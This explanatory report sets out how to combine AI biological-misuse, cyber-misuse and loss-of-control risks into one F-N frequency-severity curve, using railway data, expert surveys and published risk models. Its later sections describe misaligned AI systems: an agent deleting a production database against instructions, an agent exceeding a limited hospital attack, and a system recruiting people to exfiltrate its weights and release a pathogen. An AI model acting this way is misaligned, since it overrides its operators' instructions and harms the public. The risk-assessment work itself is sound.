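# Combining biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks from AI into one frequency-severity profile

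## What a combined risk profile is

A combined risk profile is a single curve that shows how many events a year in which AI plays a part might each kill at least ten people, at least a thousand, at least a million, and so on. Analysts mostly study the risks separately. Some estimate how far AI might help a person make a biological weapon, others look at cyberattacks, and others at AI systems that people can no longer direct or shut down. The profile combines their estimates to show the risk to society as a whole. Engineers have long used this technique for railways, petrochemical stores and nuclear plants, where they have to consider frequent small accidents and rare large ones together.

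### Reading an F-N curve

Every estimate of this kind has two parts. Frequency is the expected number of events per year, and severity is the harm from one event, measured in deaths unless the text gives another unit. Insurers make the same split, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies it to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), with one variable for the occurrence of events and another for the loss from each.

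Multiplying frequency by severity gives the expected number of deaths per year, but it doesn't show how many people a single accident could kill. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter in a Dutch engineering textbook, compares two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a probability of 1 in 100 a year, and the other kills 100 and has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Each contributes an average of 0.1 deaths a year, but a hospital preparing for the second would need a very different plan.

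An F-N curve keeps them apart. For each number of deaths N it gives the exceedance frequency, F(N): the expected number of events per year that kill N people or more. If events of some kind happen λ times a year, then

F(N) = λ × (the fraction of those events that kill at least N people).

Britain's railway records are long enough to show this with real counts. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) lists every fatal collision, derailment and overrun from 1967 to 2019, with 81 accidents and 321 deaths in all. Dividing the counts by the 53 years gives the curve.

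| N (deaths) | Accidents with N or more deaths | F(N), per year | About one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1.53 | 8 months |
| 2 | 44 | 0.83 | 14 months |
| 5 | 18 | 0.34 | 3 years |
| 10 | 5 | 0.094 | 11 years |
| 30 | 3 | 0.057 | 18 years |
| 49 | 1 | 0.019 | 53 years |

The curve's height at each number of deaths on the horizontal axis shows how often accidents killed at least that many people. Accidents that killed ten or more happened about once every eleven years. The curve can never rise from left to right, because an accident with 30 deaths is also an accident with at least 10. It is flat between 14 and 31 deaths because no accident in the record falls in that range. The right-hand end, which covers the rarest and most severe events, is called the tail. Here the tail consists of three accidents, which account for 115 of the 321 deaths.

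Both axes are usually logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the value by ten. On linear axes, a plot extending to a million deaths would squash everything below a few thousand against the left-hand edge. F(N) is a frequency, so the first value in the table can be larger than one. For rare events, the frequency and the yearly probability are nearly equal, and many sources use them interchangeably.

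Railway accidents per train-kilometre fell by about 7.4% a year over the period, and Evans puts the expected number of fatal accidents in 2019 at 0.17, roughly a ninth of the 53-year average in the table's top row. So although the table fairly describes the past half-century, it is a poor guide to the current risk of train travel. A curve for AI would go out of date much faster, so it needs to be labelled with the date it applies to.

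A combined AI risk profile would also need a different kind of input, because there is no 53-year record of AI disasters to count. The usual substitute is to approximate the curve with a finite set of scenarios, which TU Delft describes as normal practice in engineering too. A scenario is one specified chain of events with its own frequency and severity, like each of the two accidents in the textbook. The arithmetic is then the same, but each point on the curve depends on someone's judgement.

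Adding a second list from Evans's paper makes the railway example a small combined profile. This list covers collisions between trains and road vehicles, two of which killed ten or more people: Hixon in 1968, with 11 deaths, and Great Heck in 2001, with 10. Together, the lists contain seven such accidents in 53 years instead of five, or one every seven and a half years. Great Heck could plausibly go in either list, because a car came off a motorway onto the line and the crash then led to a collision between two trains. Evans enters it only with the road vehicles. If he had entered it in both lists, the combined count would have been eight.

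### The three pathways

A pathway is a broad route from AI to mass harm. The definitions of the three pathways start from the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can voluntarily use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025, according to Georgetown University's CSET. An appendix to the chapter specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must consider.

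**Biological misuse** comes from the entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. That entry covers risks from "enabling" CBRN "attacks or accidents", including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The pathway covers only deliberate biological attacks, not accidents or the other types of weapon.

**Cyber misuse** follows the Code's entry on cyber offence, which covers "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" such as infrastructure. Its examples of how AI could help include finding vulnerabilities automatically and scaling up attacks.

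**Loss of control** is the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code's list of possible origins includes misalignment with human intent, self-replication, deception and power-seeking behaviour.

Unlike the first two definitions, which name attacks, the third names a condition. Any deaths would come from what a model does after it stops taking instructions, so an analyst has to specify those actions before assigning a severity to a loss-of-control scenario. If the model then carries out a cyberattack, the scenario seems to belong under the second definition as well. The Code says that one systemic risk can trigger another.

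The profile leaves out the fourth entry, harmful manipulation, which is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" on a large scale or among powerful decision-makers. The Code describes damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, which is hard to count in deaths. Leaving it out for this reason does not imply that the risk is less serious. For example, AI-driven manipulation could deprive a country of a fair election without changing the F-N curve.

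The remaining three risks are close to those the industry already considers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the safety frameworks of the Forum's members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and finds an emerging consensus on CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. Advanced autonomous behaviour is somewhat broader than loss of control because it also includes AI that speeds up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds the same three areas in most developers' frameworks, and adds that several developers wrote new sections on manipulation, misalignment or autonomous replication in 2025.

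### Why want one curve, and why so few exist

The simplest reason to combine the risks is that the public bears all of them at once. People who could die in an engineered epidemic or a power grid collapse are not made safer by having two teams assess the dangers separately and find each one acceptable. Biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks can each pass a separate test while their total fails any test that society would have set for AI as a whole. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts methods from established safety management, defines risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. Checking whether AI stays within that limit requires an estimate of the combined risk.

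Safeguards are another reason to combine the risks, because one safeguard can affect several pathways. One example is securing a model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it. The Code's glossary has a single entry for the exfiltration of weights, which covers both theft by an outsider and a model that copies itself out. Better security can therefore reduce the risks of both misuse and loss of control, and an assessment of either one alone would undervalue it. A safeguard can also lower one risk while raising another. Suppose a developer sets an autonomous AI agent to watch for customers who want help with pathogens. The agent might lower the biological risk, which is all the biosecurity team would see, but it might also raise the risk of loss of control because it needs broad access to internal systems.

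A smaller, more practical advantage of a curve is that it avoids disputes over the word "catastrophic". Britain's National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum reports, applies the word to events with more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as its example. Two assessments aimed at preventing catastrophe may therefore cover events that differ in size by a factor of a thousand, and an F-N plot shows that difference clearly. Comparing unlike hazards is also an ordinary use of the method. *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, a paper for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, compares rail, road and air accidents.

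The lack of combined profiles for AI is largely due to how developers' safety frameworks work. A typical framework takes one domain at a time and names a capability that would be dangerous in that domain. If a model reaches it, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. Such a rule can work without estimates of how often an attack would happen or how many people it would kill. It produces a yes or no for each domain, and those answers can't be added together.

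Even where frameworks describe harms, they do not use a common unit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites one developer whose list of outcomes to prevent includes widespread economic damage through scams and the spread of high-impact biological weapons. The assessment treats these as an implicit risk tolerance and recommends stating it as probability and severity for each domain. It suggests measuring severity in money for cyber risks and in deaths for chemical and biological risks. This would improve on current practice but still leave two scales that cannot be combined directly.

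Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) encounter a similar gap in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which aims to make companies' thresholds consistent. They base their thresholds for cyber and biological misuse on expected harm. For AI that automates AI research, a capability that bears on loss of control, they use the observed rate of AI progress. Each measure may suit its domain, but a rate of progress can't be plotted on an axis of deaths.

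Nuclear engineers can often start from historical failure rates, whereas the Frontier Model Forum notes that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the quantitative ones often come from asking experts. Adding a guess about loss of control to a somewhat better estimate for cyberattacks may therefore give a total that is less reliable than the cyberattack estimate alone. That is a good reason to show wide uncertainty on the combined curve and keep the separate curves beside it, but a weaker reason not to combine them at all, because developers release models in the meantime, and each release amounts to a decision that the total risk is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* similarly argues that individual developers set a risk tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, in a form that outsiders mostly cannot interpret.

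### One model, one developer, or all of society

"The risk from AI" can mean the risk from one model, from everything one developer runs and releases, or from all the AI in society. The three are easy to confuse, and an estimate of one can be badly wrong for another.

Signatories to the Code assess the systemic risks "stemming from the model" for each of their own models. A developer's total risk is larger because it also includes older releases still in use and systems that only staff can access. The total for society includes every developer's risk, along with the risk from models whose weights anyone can download and from modified versions of those models.

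Adding up the developers' figures does not give the figure for society as a whole. If an attacker could get equally good help from any of three companies' models, and each company estimates the attacks its own model could assist, all three will count this one attack and the sum will be too high. Many developers instead estimate how much risk their model adds to what is already available. Each of the three can then correctly report that withdrawing its model would change almost nothing, because the other two would remain. The sum is then close to zero, even if the three models together have made the attack far more likely. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep" from moving baselines of this kind, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) raises the same concern.

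The same confusion can arise with limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* treats risk tolerance as society's, but recommends that each developer set one and stay within it. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to between 5 and 15 providers. If ten providers each treated society's whole tolerance as their own limit, the total risk could in the worst case reach ten times that tolerance.

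From here on, "combined profile" means the curve for society, with each scenario counted once, unless the text names a model or a developer. Most of the available testing is of single models, so that evidence still matters, but applying it to society requires further assumptions about how many people have access to a model and what else they could have used.

To build the profile, the analyst first puts the three pathways on one scale, so that a cyberattack and an epidemic both have a frequency per year and a severity in deaths. The next step is to check that no scenario is counted under two pathways, which is a harder form of the Great Heck problem. The analyst can then add the pathways' frequencies at each value of N, but must then allow for dependence, because a single event such as the theft of a model's weights could make several kinds of disaster more likely together. Once the curve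 is built, the analyst can ask which pathway contributes most in the tail. Finally, the analyst compares the total with a limit. The Code's requirement that signatories decide whether their models' systemic risks are acceptable also applies at this step.

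## Putting the three pathways on one scale

Before combining the three pathways, the analyst has to decide what counts as one event, what period the frequencies cover, whether the curves show the whole risk or only the part that AI adds, and what unit measures severity, and has to apply the same choices to all three. The choice of severity unit alone can change the frequency at a point on the cyber curve from almost zero to dozens of events a year.

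### One event, one year

Suppose an attacker uses one piece of malware to break into 1,000 hospitals in a week, and treatment delays kill one patient at each of 200 hospitals. An analyst could record this as one event with 200 deaths, or as 1,000 events, 200 of which killed one person each. The death toll is the same, but only the first record adds to the curve at N = 10 or N = 100.

The same problem arises when an epidemic comes in waves. A pandemic might kill 400,000 people in its first wave and 300,000 in each of two later waves. Counted as one event, it adds one to the number of events with at least N deaths, for every N up to a million. Counted as three events, it adds three for N up to 300,000, one for N between 300,000 and 400,000, and nothing above that.

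One workable rule groups deaths by initiating cause, the first departure from safe conditions. All the deaths that follow from one malicious decision or one release of a pathogen then count as one event, however many places or months they span. The rule is harder to apply to a criminal gang that attacks hospitals for years, since each attack might be a fresh decision. Those attacks can be counted as one event if stopping the first would have stopped the rest, and as separate events otherwise.

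The most developed cyber estimates use a different unit, the individual attempt. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the approach of SaferAI, a research organisation. For misuse, it calculates frequency as the number of attackers times the number of attempts each makes in a year, so a campaign of 1,000 intrusions counts as 1,000 attempts. That suits ransomware, where each victim suffers separately. Estimating how often cyberattacks kill many people at once requires grouping the attempts into campaigns, and the total number of attempts doesn't show which ones belong to the same campaign.

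SaferAI works with a one-year horizon, which fits the vertical axis of an F-N curve. Forecasts about loss of control often cover decades. If a forecaster gives a probability p over T years, the equivalent constant rate is

λ = −ln(1 − p) / T.

A 10% chance over 20 years becomes 0.0053 events a year, close to the 0.005 that simple division gives. A 50% chance over 10 years becomes 0.069, well above the 0.05 from division. The formula assumes that the rate stays constant, which is doubtful for AI. Someone who says 10% over 20 years may expect nearly all of that risk in the second decade, so it's better to ask directly for the probability next year.

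A short horizon also has a drawback. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios lean towards attacks that have been common in the past. They argue that new kinds of attack probably make up little of the risk over the next 12 months, but this argument gets weaker as the period gets longer.

### Total risk and added risk

People committed cybercrime before general-purpose AI existed, and they would go on doing so without it. A curve of total risk includes those attacks. Added risk leaves them out:

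F_added(N) = F_with AI(N) − F_without AI(N).

Counting every event in which AI plays a part gives a third answer, usually between the other two. If a gang asks a chatbot to write phishing emails that it would otherwise have written itself, AI has played a part but may have added nothing. For loss of control the distinction mostly disappears, because these scenarios can't happen without AI and so, as Murray and colleagues also observe, have no baseline to subtract. Combining total biological risk with added cyber risk would mix two different quantities, so the sensible choice is to use added risk for all three pathways.

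Subtracting the F-N curve without AI from the curve with AI can produce a curve that rises from left to right, which no ordinary F-N curve can do. Suppose one attack a year would kill 50 people without AI and 200 with it. The added frequency is zero at N = 10, because the attack kills at least 10 people either way, but one a year at N = 100, because it kills that many only with AI. It's safer to keep the two curves separate and subtract them only at the end.

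### Deaths or money

Deaths are the natural unit for an epidemic but a poor one for most cybercrime, where victims lose money. Anterola and colleagues measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, because converting between them would add a number that people could reasonably dispute. Ziosi and colleagues note that in established risk management, scales should be comparable but a single value isn't required. That is a fair argument for keeping two plots, but a single curve needs a single axis. The standard way to convert deaths into dollars is to use the value of a statistical life.

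Economists estimate this value from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million as its value for 2024, and it revises the figure as prices and incomes change. At that rate,

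$1 billion ÷ $13.7 million per death ≈ 73 deaths.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk to cover death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. If those two outcomes are equally bad, the law implies another exchange rate, $20 million per casualty. Legislators may not have intended to set a rate, and the law treats a serious injury like a death. Still, 50 and 73 are very close together on an axis that runs to ten million.

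So the decision to convert at all matters far more than the rate, which makes little difference. Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in losses worldwide each year, before any contribution from AI. They divide this total among ten kinds of attack and give each a number of attempts, a success rate and an average harm. The table shows the four kinds with the highest harm per success, converted at $13.7 million per death.

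| Kind of attack | Successes per year | Average harm | Converted "deaths" each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown software flaws used against well-defended organisations | 500 | $50 million | 3.6 |
| Compromise of a widely used supplier | 70 | $500 million | 36 |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 6 | $3 billion | 219 |
| Strategic compromise on a national scale | 1.2 | $10 billion | 730 |

On this conversion, cyberattacks cause the equivalent of ten or more deaths about 77 times a year and of a hundred or more about seven times a year. The conversion rate implied by SB 53 gives the same frequencies. Nearly all of these deaths are converted financial losses. The $500 billion includes what organisations spend on defending themselves, so buying better security software would raise the estimated death toll.

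Converting a yearly total is even worse. At the same rate, $500 billion becomes 36,500 deaths, which looks like one enormous disaster on the horizontal axis, although the total covers more than ten million successful attacks, most of them small. Any conversion therefore has to be applied to the losses from each event separately.

The method also fails at the other end of the scale. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, rank loss-of-control scenarios by economic impact and put human extinction at about $550 trillion. At $13.7 million per statistical life, that equals 40 million deaths, or about half a percent of the people alive. Valuing all eight billion lives at the same rate gives about 200 times as much. Neither figure means much, because the value of a statistical life is based on what individuals give up for a slightly smaller chance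 of dying, and we can't infer from that a price for everyone dying at once.

It is better to count the deaths that cyberattacks cause directly, such as patients who die when a hospital loses its systems or people who freeze in a long power cut, and to show financial losses on a second plot. The drawback is that a $10 billion attack that kills nobody does not appear on the F-N curve.

### Evidence on cyberattacks

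Cyber misuse has the best data of the three pathways, though most of it concerns money and ordinary crime. SaferAI's method turns that data into risk estimates in six steps.

1. The team chooses scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack. Its categories allow 560 combinations, which it cuts to a small set by plausibility, past frequency and the help AI could give.
2. It breaks each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that each step of the attack succeeds and the damage from a success.
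3. It estimates all of these without AI, from incident reports and historical rates.
4. It selects benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to indicate what a given AI model can do.
5. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model able to solve tasks up to a stated difficulty.
6. A simulation draws repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution for the yearly damage.

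*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, including phishing, data breaches, denial of service and ransomware. One covers ransomware groups in the middle of a five-level scale of attacker skill. As an invented example, suppose ten groups make 200 attacks each in a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. Multiplying these figures gives a total of $100 million a year.

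For an F-N curve, a total like this is less useful than the frequency and average loss behind it, here 100 events a year averaging $1 million. Plotting the curve also requires the spread of losses, because victims might all lose about the same amount or a few might lose fifty times as much as the rest. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges cover uncertainty about the average but not variation between events, so the ranges probably underestimate risks in which rare events cause much of the harm. They advise modelling the tail separately. They also treat most inputs as independent, an assumption that matters more once the analyst combines pathways.

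The third step rests partly on measured rates, whereas the fifth rests on opinion. Human experts went through the full procedure for only one of the nine models, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. SaferAI also uses language models to play the experts, and in its tests they agreed closely with one of two human groups. In a very small earlier check on the baseline numbers, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it gave to one specialist, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that specialists can spot a wrong baseline, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast the effect of a future model.

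Anterola and colleagues use a similar product, N × P × h, where N is attempts per year, P is the probability of success and h is the harm per success. (This N is unrelated to the N on an F-N curve.) Their $500 billion baseline comes from an early 2026 estimate with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and global spending on cybersecurity. The FBI's figure for 2024, $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints, is a count rather than an estimate, but it includes only what victims chose to report.

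The split into ten kinds of attack is less certain, because the paper states that its values were chosen to add up to $500 billion. It then estimates the harm that AI would add if anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's April 2026 model, Mythos Preview. For phishing, it assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI, 20% more with it, a 12% success rate for the extra attempts and a loss of $10,000 per success, which comes to $19.2 billion a year. This counts only the extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 80 million from 10% to 12%, it would add another $16 billion.

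All ten kinds together account for $67.9 billion in added harm a year. About 73% of it comes from low-skill, high-volume crime, where the authors think AI helps defenders most. Their central estimate leaves out any harm that defensive AI would prevent. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from low-skill, high-volume crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

The calculation also uses test results, but it is still an estimate. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and the calculation uses 60% as the success rate of AI-assisted attacks on large firms. Multiplying SaferAI's estimates for the separate steps of a ransomware attack gives 8.4% for what should be the same quantity. The reason for this sevenfold gap remains an open question.

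Sorting Anterola and colleagues' inputs by severity shows that almost none of their $67.9 billion annual total comes from incidents as large as the $1 billion threshold in SB 53. In the two categories that average more than $1 billion per success, AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks a year, or one every 380 years. Anterola and colleagues warn against reading the annual total as a forecast of one such incident.

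The tail is low because they assume that AI barely helps the most sophisticated attackers. They rate this assumption as unimportant, which is reasonable when summing expected losses, since it affects only a small share of the total. But it may be the most important assumption in the model for an F-N curve.

### Evidence on biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues tried the same formula on biological misuse and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold. The number of sophisticated attacks in the modern era is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attempt, and the harm from one is hypothetical. Incident data will eventually contradict a badly wrong cyber estimate, but no comparable record exists for checking biological estimates.

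The absence of attacks limits how high their rate is likely to be. If 50 years pass without a large attack, a standard statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/50, or 0.06 a year. This excludes a rate of one per decade, but it can't distinguish one every 50 years from one every 5,000, and those are the rates in dispute.

Tests of AI models measure only part of the risk of a biological attack. Anterola and colleagues describe six stages of an attack, from planning to evading detection, in which some barriers are mainly informational and others are physical or depend on hands-on skill. Most tests address the informational barriers. In Anthropic's trials, experts' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but Anthropic judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and the results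 came without confidence intervals. A protocol that scores twice as high doesn't imply that an attack is twice as likely, because the plan may still fail at a stage the trial didn't test.

That leaves expert judgement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but fell to 0.4% if safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA were also in place.

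The condition may already be met. Anterola and colleagues report that leading models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with about 22% for individual experts, though a top team would score higher than individual experts.

The survey's estimates are opinions, but they are in the form a combined profile needs, a frequency per year at a stated number of deaths. At N = 100,000, they imply about 0.003 events a year in the baseline case and 0.015 with the more capable AI, so AI adds about 0.012. This difference is approximate because the median expert may differ from one question to the next. The survey's category of human-caused epidemics may also be broader than deliberate attacks. The estimates give only one point on the curve, so they don't determine its slope or how many such epidemics would kill ten million.

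### Evidence on loss of control

Ziosi and colleagues say the main obstacle to measuring loss of control is the lack of historical data. Murray and colleagues believe their six steps could extend to it, but have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. SaferAI is now taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

The work by Stix and colleagues helps with severity. They reviewed 130 publications and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of economic impact. They use these to distinguish three degrees:

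- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at very high cost.
- **Strict loss of control** covers harm that is both maximal and permanent, such as human extinction.

The line between the first two is about $1.4 billion, which is the threshold the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. The paper describes each scenario by its severity and its persistence (how hard it would be to interrupt the harm), but uses the same economic estimate for both. The two-dimensional chart therefore contains only one measurement per scenario, and a brief catastrophe looks the same as a slower one with an equal cost.

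The taxonomy contains no frequencies, and Stix and colleagues say explicitly that they don't estimate likelihood. The share of scenarios that end in extinction, four of 12, shouldn't be read as the share of loss-of-control events that would. Stix and colleagues suspect that extinction appears often because its cost is easy to calculate. Two other scenarios are engineered pandemics and one is a cybersecurity incident, so some of these scenarios could also be on another team's list.

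Small failures do happen. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The Code of Practice's broad definition could include this as a loss of control, at the mild end of Deviation. A good register of such incidents would give a measured rate of minor failures. To estimate the rate of mass deaths from it, an analyst would also need to know what fraction of failures grow by many orders of magnitude. No one has measured that fraction, so every loss-of-control value on an F-N curve that counts deaths by the thousand is currently a matter of opinion.

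### An invented example

The table below gives invented numbers for a worked example. They cover the risk that AI adds to society as a whole in a single year. Severity is the number of actual deaths, with no financial losses converted into deaths, and everything that follows from one initiating cause counts as one event.

| Invented F(N), events per year | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 | N = 10 million |
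|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| Biological misuse | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Loss of control | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

The first entry means that AI adds one cyberattack with at least ten deaths every 50 years on average. Each column includes the events in the columns to its right, so subtracting one column from another gives the rate of events between their two thresholds. For cyber misuse, AI adds 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019 events a year that kill at least 10 people but fewer than 1,000.

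In these invented figures, the pathways differ more in how steeply frequency falls as the death toll rises than in how high it is overall. Between N = 10 and N = 100,000, the cyber frequency falls by a factor of 2,000, as it might if most attacks interrupted services that people could restore. The loss-of-control frequency falls by a factor of only four. Among events that kill at least ten people, 1% of biological events and 10% of loss-of-control events kill ten million or more. The zero in the cyber row means that the analyst included no cyber scenario of that size, which doesn't rule one out.

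These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and real estimates could look quite different. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey implies an added biological frequency of about 0.012 at N = 100,000, some 24 times the invented value. The analyst still has to check that no scenario appears in two rows.

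## Counting each scenario once when misuse and misalignment overlap

Biological and cyber risks are defined by the means of harm, whereas loss-of-control risks are defined by their cause and could lead to deaths by any means. If an AI system escapes its developer's control and releases a pathogen, the biosecurity and loss-of-control teams both have good reason to list the scenario. Adding their lists then counts one pandemic twice. Evans had the same difficulty with the Great Heck crash, but that accident had already happened and had a name. Two teams may describe a future pandemic so differently that nobody notices they mean the same event.

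Up to five of the 12 loss-of-control scenarios from Stix and colleagues could also be on another team's list. These are the two pandemics, the cybersecurity incident and two disruptions of critical infrastructure, which a cyber team might well include. This is a count of what people have written about, so it can't be used as a frequency, but it suggests that the overlap is not negligible.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach, which groups risks by features such as which actor has bad intent, instead of by domains such as cyber offence. Misuse means that a user instructs a system to do harm. Misalignment means that the system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. The other two areas are mistakes, where the system doesn't realise it is causing harm, and structural risks, where many parties interact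 and no single one is at fault. The paper calls these areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". That is fine for choosing defences, because having two defences against one danger does no damage. When risks are added together, however, overlaps can cause a scenario to be counted twice, and gaps can leave one out of the total.

Double counting occurs when a single event fits two descriptions and is counted under both. If a cyberattack makes a separate biological attack more likely, they are two dependent events, so counting each of them is not double counting.

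### Four mixed scenarios

Suppose an AI system runs experiments in a company's automated laboratory. It is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend, and it releases a pathogen. The deaths are all from infectious disease, and no person wanted this to happen.

Mixed scenarios can also begin with a criminal. For example, an extortionist tells an AI agent to lock one hospital's billing computers, but the agent disables the systems that run the wards in 300 hospitals, and patients die. The extortionist meant to do harm, but not to shut down wards or kill patients. The deaths would not have happened if either he had not attempted the extortion or the agent had kept to his instructions.

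Attackers who steal a model's weights and run the model on their own computers may find that they can't direct it or shut it down. The theft is a cyberattack, but any resulting deaths would come later and perhaps by some other means. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the theft of weights as a major contributor to misuse because thieves are effectively in the position of the model's designers and can adapt it to serve their own preferences. That reasoning holds only if the adaptation works. Otherwise, the thieves have a misaligned model, just as a careless developer would, and probably less ability to contain it.

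Finally, a misaligned system might recruit people. Shah and colleagues mention one that gets a malicious actor to help it copy its own weights out of the developer's computers, which they call a combination of misuse and misalignment. But the helpers needn't be malicious. Some might help for pay without asking why, and others might believe they were doing tasks for a research company.

The table shows where each scenario goes under three possible rules. For the recruited helpers, it assumes that they release a pathogen.

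| Scenario | By initiating cause | By means of harm | By human intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned system causes a pandemic | Loss of control | Biological | Loss of control |
| Agent exceeds a limited cyberattack | Cyber misuse | Cyber | Unclear, because the person intended a smaller harm |
| Stolen model acts on its own | Cyber misuse, or loss of control if the theft is only a background condition | Depends on what the model does | Unclear, because the thieves intended the theft but not the deaths |
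| Misaligned system recruits helpers | Loss of control | Biological | Depends on what the helpers knew |

A fourth option is to put all of them in a separate mixed category.

### Sorting by means or by intent

The means of harm is the easiest thing to establish. Doctors can identify a virus without knowing who released it or why. Much of the severity estimate also depends on the means, since the same epidemiological model applies whether a terrorist or an AI started the outbreak. The biosecurity team should probably estimate the deaths from every pandemic on the list, whatever rule the analyst chooses for the frequencies.

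Assigning scenarios to pathways by how people die would leave almost nothing under loss of control. A system that nobody controls still has to kill people somehow, so each loss-of-control scenario would move to biology, to cyber or to some other means. Only scenarios that don't specify how people die would remain. For scenarios that end in human extinction, Stix and colleagues note that it might make sense to record the event just before extinction instead. If that event were a pandemic, these scenarios would move to biology too.

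Many scenarios also involve several mechanisms in sequence. Stix and colleagues sorted their scenarios by outcome because the mechanisms were multiple, often cascading, and "largely impossible to consistently and clearly delineate".

Sorting scenarios by human intent comes closest to the ordinary distinction between a crime and an accident. It also helps people choose safeguards. A developer can stop malicious people by vetting customers, refusing requests and guarding the weights, but needs better training, close monitoring and narrow permissions to deal with a misaligned system.

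Many people neither want a disaster nor take proper care to avoid one. A commenter on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* reads the post as claiming that a substantial part of the existential risk from AI, maybe most of it, comes from negligence without intent to harm, which would fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replies in the same discussion that calling something an accident needn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He may be right about the word, but if negligence accounts for that much of the risk, sorting scenarios by intent would leave a substantial part of it, maybe most, in neither class.

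Classifying a scenario by intent also requires deciding whose intent counts. In the theft scenario, the developer, the thieves and the thieves' customers may all want different things. In the recruitment scenario, the answer depends on what the helpers were thinking, which an investigator may never find out and a forecaster cannot know.

### Sorting by initiating cause

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) raised a more basic objection to dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents, which was by then the prevailing approach. They argued that both labels tend to draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved, when the chain is often much longer.

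In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Calling the death a technical accident leaves out the engineers' decision and the pressures behind it.

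Assigning scenarios by initiating cause answers part of the objection, but the analyst then has to decide where the causal chain starts, which isn't obvious. The brake was disabled because of worries about careers, which arose from a competitive market. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want policymakers to look that far back, because in many situations changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what triggered the slide.

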